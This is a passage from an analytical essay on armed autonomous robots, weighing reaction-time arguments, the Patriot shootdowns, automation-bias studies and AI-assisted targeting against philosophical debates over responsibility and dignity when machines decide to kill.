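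A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, arrives about 17 seconds after the ship's radar first detects it at 5 kilometres. At 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, it arrives in about 7 seconds. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the gun's range as only a couple of miles, so the gun can't use all of that time.

If an officer needs five seconds to approve a shot, the faster missile would by then be 1.6 kilometres from the ship, with a little over two seconds left. The slower one would still be 3.5 kilometres away and just out of range, so waiting for approval would not delay the shot. But this assumes a single missile and an officer who notices it at once. If four arrived together, there would be too little time to approve each shot separately, even if the missiles were slow.

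### A minute inside a building

A minute is more than three times as long as the slower missile's flight and eight times as long as the faster one's. A remote operator already watching through Phantom's cameras could study the man with the long object for ten seconds, move the robot to see him from another side, order him to drop the object and wait for his response, perhaps all within 40 seconds.

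"Under a minute" can also mean two seconds, and a gunman already aiming at a hostage may leave no time for any of these steps. An operator looking after several robots might also need most of the minute to understand what is happening in the room with this one. An army can partly solve the second problem by giving each robot that enters a house its own operator and letting the robots that carry water share one.

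Replacing the invented numbers in the earlier example with variables gives a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that the man is a real gunman, and *q* the chance that a real gunman kills someone while the robot waits for an answer. If the operator always answers correctly, firing at once saves more lives on average only when *pq* is greater than 1 − *p*. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, *q* has to be above 11 per cent, but if it is right half the time, *q* would have to be above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

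Engineers can try to save the soldier or the hostage by letting the robot fire by itself. They can also reduce *q* by getting a person's answer sooner, for instance with clearer video and an operator who is already watching. This second option would often be available in a house, but not against a very fast missile.

### Defending a crew and defending a robot

Phalanx also has an easier job than Phantom because it shoots at objects, and it protects a crew who can't get off the ship in 17 seconds.

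Phantom has no life of its own to defend, so when nobody else is in danger, *q* is zero and firing early can't save anyone, however good the software is. The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters who aren't threatening anybody, so a robot that waits might let a fighter escape. That would be a military setback, but not the life-saving emergency Pathak describes.

The one good reason for Phantom to shoot quickly is to defend other people, but this is also one of the harder cases for the software. Suppose two men are fighting over a rifle while a woman shouts at them. The robot has to work out which man is the attacker, as well as avoid the recognition errors discussed in the previous section. It could also step between a gunman and a hostage, which a soldier would do only at great personal risk.

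### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming may be a better argument for autonomy than speed, and it has already changed how drones work in Ukraine. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and nearly all of them need a continuous link to an operator. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can break that link, and most drones then crash or drift off course.

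Both armies have responded by automating parts of the job, such as navigation and target recognition. Saving labour is another motive, since a single small attack drone can need a team of three to six people. CSIS isn't entirely consistent about how far this has gone. The paper that found no complete autonomy in the field also states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

A drone in the air can't wait long for the signal to return, because its battery will run out, but Phantom could stand still in a hallway for hours if the company's battery figures are right. Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers can't affect. A robot in a house could drop small radio relays as it goes or trail a fibre, though the fibre might snag on a door. With these options, the case for letting the robot choose its own targets holds only where the army can't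 restore the link, can't wait, and has strong evidence that no civilians are inside.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Defenders of autonomy could reply that human approval is often a formality, so removing it would lose little. The US Army's Patriot missile system is a good test of this claim because crews can choose how much control to keep. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

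During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews relied largely on automation. In March a battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard. Two days later a battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. The pilot fired on the battery, believing it was an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

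Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system, had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that after the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire, and one did. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

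Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Part of the reason, as in the apartment block, is that real targets were rare. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, so even a tiny error rate could produce as many false targets as real ones. The board still judged the missile defence a "substantial success" because none of the nine missiles did any damage, but it recommended giving operators more control.

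That control can make a weapon much less useful. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the change.

The shootdowns are strong evidence against relying on a person to stop a machine at the last moment. A general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone supervising Phantom would also struggle to stay alert after watching it search forty empty houses. The crews had also learned to trust the software, so requiring them to approve each shot might not have saved the Tornado. Hawley considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

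### How often people follow bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

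They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among people who got advice from the AI, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, but knowing a lot seems to make them less willing. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

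In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people who had attended university. They estimated that, in easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the others 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove that.

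Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and concluded that distrust of AI was the more common problem. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they analysed closely matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it.

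These results suggest that a human approver can add a lot. In the apartment block with ten fighters, the software wrongly flagged 4.5 civilians on average. If operators went along with wrong suggestions as often as the cadets did, about 0.4 of those civilians would remain as approved targets, or 0.8 at the other group's rate. If they approved everything, all 4.5 would. (This is only an illustration. Identifying aircraft is a different task, and a dark room might fool the operator and the software in the same way.)

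The experiment also made it easier for people to judge independently than a battle would. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas Phantom's operator might first see the man with a red box already around him. Showing the picture for a few seconds before the box appears could help. Better software won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes when the automation was consistently accurate.

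### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. One of the Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed in 2024 said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man (extract in Longreads, 2024). Fortune (2024) summarised further claims that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, that its list once held up to 37,000 people, and that officers knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. If that means one in ten people on the list was there by mistake, up to 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

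Abraham's sources were anonymous, and Fortune couldn't verify their account. The Israeli military replied, according to The Conversation, that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts partly compatible, because both describe a machine assessing targets first and they differ mainly on what people did afterwards. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that people made decisions in seconds was probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders accepted mattered more.

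If the 20-second account is true, the short check was mostly a choice about staffing and priorities, because checking a name on a list is less urgent than stopping a missile about to hit a ship. At ten minutes per name, 20 analysts working eight hours a day could have checked 37,000 names in under 40 working days. Ten minutes is 30 times as long as 20 seconds, though it may still be too little for a decision to kill someone.

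### AI-assisted strikes on Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the best-documented case of AI speeding up attacks while people formally kept the final decision. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for attacking them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

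After three weeks, the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day, according to an estimate relayed by Al-Monitor (2026). The total passed 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That averages one target every four minutes around the clock, compared with one every 86 seconds on the first day. These averages don't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many officers worked at once and could have prepared some targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

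Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. The AI tools saved time mainly by shortening earlier steps that had taken hours or days. One of the most useful gains was defensive, with warnings of Iranian threats reaching American cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. So armies can become much faster without removing the final human decision.

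But the war also showed how little that decision can protect people. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Media reports attributed the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed. A UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The school was a fixed target, so somebody could have checked whether it was still a military site before the strike.

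Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results. Otherwise an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) attempted such a check on early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

Speed didn't end the war either. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

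### Between approving each shot and full autonomy

An army can require a person to approve every shot, let a robot do whatever its software recommends, or let the robot fire unless an operator vetoes the shot. Requiring approval and allowing a veto can produce the same result if the operator answers in time. If nobody answers, the robot fires under the veto system but not under the approval system.

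| Form of control | What a person decides | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each attack | Whether to attack this target | The robot holds fire |
| Human veto | Whether to stop this attack | The robot fires after a delay |
| Authorisation limited by area and time | Where, when and what kind of target | The robot fires within those limits |

Authorisation limited by area and time works best when the commander knows what is in the area. Phantom might be free to shoot at drones above a garden for 20 minutes. The same permission to shoot people in a family home would leave the hardest decision, whom to shoot, to the software. More narrowly, an operator could approve an attack on one particular man for the next five seconds. If the link failed, the approval would expire before the man had much time to surrender, although five seconds is long enough to drop a rifle.

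A veto helps only if the supervisor has time to use it. Phantom could mark its target and wait ten seconds before firing, but ten seconds is too long in the emergencies that supposedly justify the veto, and two seconds is too short for most people to notice a mistake. The link also has to work. If jamming cut it, the robot would become unsupervised without anyone choosing that, so it should fire only while it can confirm that the supervisor is connected.

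Holding fire by default is the safest rule for most of Phantom's work, because waiting usually risks only the robot. The army could apply it whenever the link drops, the software's confidence is low or a time limit expires. But a hostage or a soldier already inside would sometimes die because the robot held fire. A narrow exception could let Phantom fire if it detects someone shooting at people and the operator hasn't answered within a few seconds. The robot would still have to identify the right shooter, and soldiers would have to resist widening the exception after every close call.

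Foundation could use unarmed robots to find out how often such an exception would matter. In training exercises, Phantom could record each moment its software would have fired, whether it had picked the right person, and how long the operator took to answer. Those records would provide estimates of *p* and *q*, but no such figures appear to be public.

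## Who is responsible, and is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

Even if engineers solve most of the problems described so far, and Phantom recognises fighters at least as well as a good soldier does, it will still sometimes kill the wrong person. Some critics object that nobody could fairly be held responsible for such a death. Others think a machine shouldn't decide to kill anyone, including an enemy whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. More accurate software would make wrongful deaths rarer, but it wouldn't by itself resolve either objection.

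### A man who raises his hands

An Army captain sends an autonomous Phantom into a house for 20 minutes, with permission to shoot armed fighters. A sergeant outside watches through its cameras and can stop it. In the back room a man drops his rifle and raises his hands, and Phantom shoots him. The law of war protected him once he had clearly surrendered. A soldier who knowingly shot him would have committed a war crime.

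A robot can't commit a crime, so investigators would have to look at the people behind it, and much would depend on what each of them intended or knew. The International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes. Some other courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. American military law also punishes some deaths caused by serious carelessness.

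The sergeant could be guilty if she saw the raised hands, had time to stop the robot and deliberately let it fire. If she was looking at her phone, she might have neglected her duty. If she had only half a second to stop it, she probably did nothing wrong.

The captain would be guilty if he sent Phantom in knowing that it shot people who surrendered. He would be careless if he never read a test report showing that it failed to notice raised hands in the dark. But if the report showed that Phantom handled 999 surrenders in 1,000 correctly, and he kept to every limit the Army had set, it would be hard to say what he should have done differently.

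A programmer who made the robot ignore raised hands, or who hid test failures while knowing how the Army would use it, might share the guilt for the killing. An ordinary programming mistake would rarely make the programmer guilty.

The International Criminal Court can't try companies, but the man's relatives might sue Foundation for selling a defective product. Christof Heyns (2013), then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, doubted in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that such suits would help victims much. He wrote that product liability law was largely untested on robots, and that victims would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do it. American courts have also protected arms makers. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the government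 and companies that helped build the ship's weapons system. An appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. Even a successful claim against Foundation might be worth little, since the company couldn't pay its own staff in autumn 2026.

Finally, the United States is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, whether or not any individual is guilty of a crime. The man's government would usually have to pursue the claim for his family. In 1996, eight years after the airliner was shot down, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims, without admitting legal responsibility.

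### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that for a sufficiently autonomous weapon, a search like this one will fail. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The software may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument goes roughly like this:

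1. An army may fight only in ways that allow someone to answer fairly for the people it kills.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for a choice they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't either, because the order to attack doesn't determine what an autonomous weapon does.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

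He defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. If no one will answer for an enemy's death, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why the person died. His practical reason is that prosecutors can't deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit.

If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may do things its programmers never intended. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

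A commander is normally responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, but a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow thinks blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of that choice. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an officer to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

An army could lock up or destroy the machine itself, but this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that people took seriously. Scrapping a Phantom would be no more of a punishment than scrapping a truck. A machine that could suffer in that way would matter morally, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea of punishing robots more seriously.

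Sparrow's argument depends heavily on what "autonomous" means. He had in mind machines that act on something like their own beliefs and desires. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon may be similar enough to artillery for the commander to be responsible for it. The most likely cause of the shooting in the back room, a vision model mistaking raised hands for someone taking aim, is this simpler kind of unpredictability. His argument is therefore weaker against the robots Foundation might build soon than against the ones he imagined, though it would be stronger if Phantom kept learning between missions.

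Having a human approve each attack doesn't completely remove the problem either. Sparrow points out that a pilot may decide to fire because an AI system has marked an aircraft as hostile. Similarly, a sergeant who approves a shot because Phantom has drawn a red box around a man could take the blame for the software's mistake.

### Bridges, drugs and robots

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers to reject his premise about the commander. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller argue that the children's limited independence does not excuse Kony or his adult lieutenants, because people who give weapons to someone unfit to use them are responsible for what follows.

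This is convincing for a captain who knows that Phantom is bad at recognising surrender. It doesn't settle the case of a captain whose robot passed its tests, because he had good reason to think it was fit for the job. For such cases, Simpson and Müller turn to ordinary engineering.

Suppose a bridge collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton truck across it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause was a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, since making the bridge strong enough would have taken money from better uses. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be.

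This can be hard to judge from one case. If it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single hallucinating patient doesn't show that anything is wrong with the drug. The maker may owe him compensation without deserving blame. Similarly, the man's death alone doesn't show whether Phantom is reliable enough. To judge that, the Army would need records from a very large number of surrenders.

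The bridge and drug comparisons contradict Sparrow's first premise, at least if answering for a death means deserving blame for it. Simpson and Müller accept that robots might kill some people wrongly without anyone being to blame. They think this can be permissible as long as the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk is as low as the technology allows.

An obvious objection is that people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the people in the back room never asked for Phantom. The robot protects its owner's soldiers and leaves the danger with people on the other side. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 of them would be expected to die. A government could change this in several ways:

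| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Raise the risk for some people to protect the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for some people saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Reducing risk unequally leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that a sufficiently accurate robot would reduce risk unequally, because it would remove the danger to one side's soldiers and lower it for the other side's civilians.

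This is a good answer if every group becomes safer. But a robot might be better than soldiers at sparing residents and worse at recognising surrender, and then fighters who gave up would be like the million people whose risk went up. Simpson and Müller's comparison also assumes that soldiers would otherwise have attacked. And if a remote operator would make fewer mistakes, an autonomous Phantom fails their second condition wherever the army could use the operator instead.

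### Could a commander or a government answer for the robot?

Commanders already answer for their soldiers, who are independent agents. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, an officer can be guilty if he knew or should have known that subordinates were going to commit a crime and failed to prevent it, or if he failed to punish them afterwards. This is a reply to the claim that commanders can't fairly answer for what they don't directly control.

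The doctrine doesn't fit a robot neatly, because Phantom can't commit a crime that the captain should have prevented or punished. Heyns also questioned whether commanders would understand the programming well enough for a court to convict them. He suggested changing the rules to cover such weapons. A new rule might make an officer liable for using a robot that he should have known was likely to attack protected people.

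Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of high enough standing could volunteer beforehand to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. They also deny that a commander's lack of control makes it unfair to blame him, since a general who agreed to the arrangement would have little reason to object. He would also have a strong personal reason to demand better tests. But a promise to take the blame can't make him guilty of murder. He could resign or lose his rank, and relatives of the people killed would at least know whom to ask for an explanation.

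Wood (2024) thinks there will almost always be people who are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying a weapon and for what follows, and that the hype about autonomy obscures this. This is close to Horowitz's view that autonomy only moves the last point of human responsibility. Both are right that somebody sent the robot in, but a court would still have to work out whether doing so was a crime, a mistake or a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

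The state could be held responsible instead of an individual. The government approved Phantom, bought it and sent it to war, so it is a natural candidate, and Heyns recommended relying more on state responsibility. The state could pay compensation even where no one committed a crime. But the money would come from taxpayers, while the officials who approved the robot might lose nothing. State responsibility also wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks respect for the dead man requires a particular human being to answer for his death.

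### What criminal law would leave uncovered

If the captain knew that Phantom shot people who surrendered, there is no gap in responsibility, because he used a weapon to kill protected people and the robot's independence does not excuse him.

If he was only careless, the International Criminal Court would probably not convict him, because it generally requires intent and knowledge. An American court-martial might convict him of a lesser crime than murder if he was careless enough, but his carelessness may have been one of several small failures. Perhaps the sergeant was tired, the captain skimmed the report, the engineers tested too few dark rooms and the officials in Washington didn't ask about the tests. Together these failures killed the man, though each may be too minor for a conviction.

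The Pentagon could narrow this gap through policy, for instance by requiring captains to read the surrender tests before every mission and disciplining those who don't. Heyns proposed assigning responsibility before a robot goes into action, installing recording devices and reviewing the footage after every killing. These measures would make it easier to find out who made a mistake. But a Pentagon directive can't create a new crime. Only Congress or a treaty could make careless use of an autonomous weapon a serious offence in its own right.

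At the earlier error rate of one wrongful shooting in 1,000 rooms, the captain who sends Phantom into one room has little reason to expect a wrongful death, but an official who approves it for 100,000 rooms can be almost certain that there will be some. The official doesn't know who will die and never orders an attack on any of them. Criminal law doesn't usually treat this kind of foresight as intent to kill. If it did, approving a motorway could count as murder, because some people will foreseeably die on it. The official's approval could still be reckless if a safer robot or a human operator was available.

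In the remaining cases everyone was careful and the robot failed anyway. Any law that made someone guilty of this would punish a person who had done nothing wrong, which Sparrow also considers unjust. But nobody is to blame either when a human soldier honestly and reasonably mistakes a surrender for an attack. Sparrow accepts that this sometimes happens with accidents, but he objects to weapons for which it is typical. So it matters how often nobody can be blamed, and such cases would be much rarer with a well-tested robot that has fixed software and a recorder than with one that learns in the field and keeps no records.

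Some defenders of autonomous weapons see less human guilt as an advantage. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that young adults now carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars, and that machines that reliably obeyed the law would spare them some of that guilt and psychological harm. Others worry about reducing guilt, because people who expect to feel guilty may be slower to kill.

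### The argument from dignity

Heyns asked whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if someone could be held responsible for every death. If it is, he wrote, this is an "overriding consideration", and no level of accuracy could justify the weapons. The objection applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians, so by that reasoning an autonomous Phantom would wrong the man in the back room even if he had kept hold of his rifle.

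Heyns argued from the value of life that a human being should make the decision to kill and bear the moral burden of it. A machine has no life to lose and does not understand what death means to the person in front of it. If it makes the decision, someone may be killed without any human having considered whether that particular person should die. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article that favours a ban, bases its objection on human dignity, the worth each person has as a human being. Guterres and Pope Leo appeal to similar ideas.

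Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision before each use of lethal force. On this view, a killing without that decision is arbitrary even if the victim was a lawful target. Asaro compares this to a trial, where a defendant is entitled to have a person hear the case and ask whether the rules should apply to it, even though a program might reach the correct verdict more often than a judge. Heyns made a related comparison with courts' reluctance to try people in their absence.

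Surrender is the best example for this argument, because a man who raises his hands is asking someone to spare him. Even if Phantom detected the gesture perfectly, there might be no one to receive his request. The comparison with a trial is weaker in other situations. For example, the law of war allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy, who has no chance to plead his case to the soldier.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that fully autonomous weapons would probably violate the Martens Clause, an old provision in the law of war that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Widespread moral revulsion would then be a legal argument against the weapons, but governments disagree about what the public conscience requires and whether the clause can ban a weapon by itself.

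### Acting for moral reasons

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises a related objection from the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser. They argue that using these weapons would be wrong even if machines made moral decisions as well as humans do, because a machine can't act for the right reasons.

Their example is a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. Most people would be disturbed to have him in the army even if he obeyed every rule and shot only lawful targets, which suggests that a soldier's reasons matter as well as his actions. If Phantom shot a gunman who was threatening a hostage, it would be producing an output that its designers wanted. It wouldn't be acting out of racism, but it wouldn't be acting to protect the hostage either, at least not in the sense that a person would.

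*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. A machine that can't act for a bad reason may be preferable to a soldier who will probably, but not certainly, act for a good one. The example of the racist soldier can also support this reply, because people object to his bad motive and Phantom has no motive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would say that having no moral reasons is a defect too, and they compare such a machine to a sociopath who feels nothing about killing. But people worry about a sociopath partly because of what he might do next, and it is hard to tell how much unease would remain if his good behaviour were guaranteed.

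They also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a set of rules, so a programmed machine can't exercise it. This argument was stronger against the software of 2015 than it is against today's. Modern AI models learn from examples and don't work through a written list of moral rules. They may still judge badly, but the lack of a complete rulebook for ethics isn't enough to show it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this case and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle.

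### Bombs and mines don't deliberate either

Any objection of this kind has to explain how autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones. Sparrow, building on his earlier remarks about respect, argued in *Robots and Respect* that using autonomous weapons fails to express respect for the enemy, or even expresses contempt. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the difference between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter much to a soldier whether a human or a machine kills him.

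A crew that bombs the house from several kilometres up never sees the three people in the back room, and a bomb can't judge whether any of them deserves to die. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the bomb makes no choice, because the crew has already decided to destroy the house and everyone in it. When the captain sends in Phantom, he hasn't decided that this man will die, and the software picks the man out from the other two.

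That is a real difference, but it oddly implies that killing all three people with a bomb would show more respect for their dignity than killing one of them with a robot. Someone who holds this view could answer that bombing a house to kill one man is usually wrong for other reasons. That answer lets them oppose the bombing, but it doesn't explain why using the robot would be worse.

Land mines are an easier case for the critics. Nobody decides whom a mine will kill. Sparrow and Heyns both count this against mines, and Heyns gives it as one reason for banning them. So the critics are at least consistent, although the harm mines do to civilians was enough to justify a ban without any argument about dignity.

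Simpson and Müller expect the feeling of disrespect to fade. People were reluctant to use supermarket self-checkouts and then got used to them. Artillery kills strangers from a great distance, and few people now think it more insulting than a rifle. They argue that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, as it does with insulting gestures. They are probably right that the feeling will fade, but people can also get used to things that are wrong.

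*Crimes of Dispassion* relies less on how the victim sees his death. It argues that autonomous killing dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint. If so, the captain may send Phantom into the fiftieth house with much less thought than into the first. The danger isn't unique to autonomous weapons, since an analyst who approves names from a computer's list all day may become just as careless.

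### What an absolute objection costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 fighters surrender during a war, and that human soldiers would wrongly kill 50 of them while autonomous robots would wrongly kill 20. Refusing to use the robots would then lead to 30 more deaths. Someone who objects absolutely to machines deciding to kill has to refuse even if the robots would kill only one, which would lead to 49 more deaths.

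Asaro replies that these aren't the only choices. If software recognises surrender better than soldiers do, an army can use it to advise the person who decides. If operators with good advice killed 22, insisting on a human decision would lead to two extra deaths instead of 30. This is a strong reply wherever an operator is available. It is weaker when jamming cuts the link or the operator is too slow, and people sometimes reject correct advice.

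Heyns questioned the comparison itself, because it measures robots against the minimum that the law requires of soldiers, and humans can do better than that. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that a person can feel mercy and decline to kill an enemy they could lawfully kill. Those spared lives don't appear in a count of wrongful killings. An army could program some mercy into Phantom, such as a rule never to shoot a sleeping soldier, and would risk only the robot by doing so. But no programmer can list in advance every situation in which a decent person would hold fire.

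An absolutist can also accept that refusing to let machines decide to kill may lead to more deaths. Many people think torture is always wrong, even in hypothetical cases where it would save lives. But the cases differ, because a torturer deliberately makes a helpless person suffer, while a robot that shoots an armed enemy does something a soldier could lawfully do. The absolutist has to show that letting a machine decide is wrong enough to justify extra deaths among people who may not share the principle, including civilians.

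Few of these writers hold such a strict position consistently. Heyns called the moral question overriding, but he recommended a moratorium and left room for governments to show that particular uses should be allowed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say their objection is a serious reason against autonomous weapons, but saving enough lives could outweigh it. On that view, before removing Phantom's remote operator, the Army would need good evidence that the robot causes far fewer wrongful deaths without one. No such evidence is public, so for now even this milder objection is a reason to keep the operator.

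## Would armed robots deter war or make it more likely?

Pathak thinks that the United States has to build armed humanoids because China and Russia will, and that a large force of them would prevent wars. Public records give a fair idea of what those countries are building. It is harder to judge whether robots would prevent wars, because no two robot armies have ever faced each other. The closest evidence comes from drones and wargames.

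### What China is building

Baptista reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents for Reuters in September 2026. Chinese military institutions are testing humanoids, looking for equipment to train them and studying how they could fight beside troops. But the review found no evidence that any operational unit has an armed humanoid.

In August 2025, researchers at a Chinese military university modelled a mission similar to Pathak's favourite, an assault on an enemy-held building. Six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, joined ground troops in clearing it room by room. The researchers assumed equipment that might exist in five to ten years. They didn't specify the robots' weapons, when the robots could fire or how they would treat civilians.

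China's known military spending on humanoids is small. The army tried to buy one in May 2025, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data. Secret projects may be much larger. China also has a strong commercial industry, which shipped about 95 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025. In November 2025 the government created a 65-member committee to set standards for humanoids. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks the committee is partly meant to align the industry with the army's priorities.

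Most of what China has made public about military humanoids keeps a person involved. The state arms company Norinco offers a remote-control system for its humanoid, Fuxi. At an event for army cadets in Nanjing, the military showed a robot that copies the movements of a person wearing sensors, according to NextGen Defense. A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, predicted that humanoids would move towards "primary combat", but discussed letting them fire at a living target only after a human had verified it. Dang reports in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* that the newspaper has also warned of "indiscriminate killings".

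Pathak is right that China is working on military humanoids, but that doesn't show that the United States must soon let Phantom choose its own targets. Fankhauser, the robotics adviser, told the BBC it was "fanciful" to think China could fight effectively with humanoids if a war over Taiwan started today, according to Hiru News. An American programme could also help China catch up. Baptista noted that Unitree had based its best-selling robot dogs on innovations paid for by the US military.

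### Russia and Ukraine

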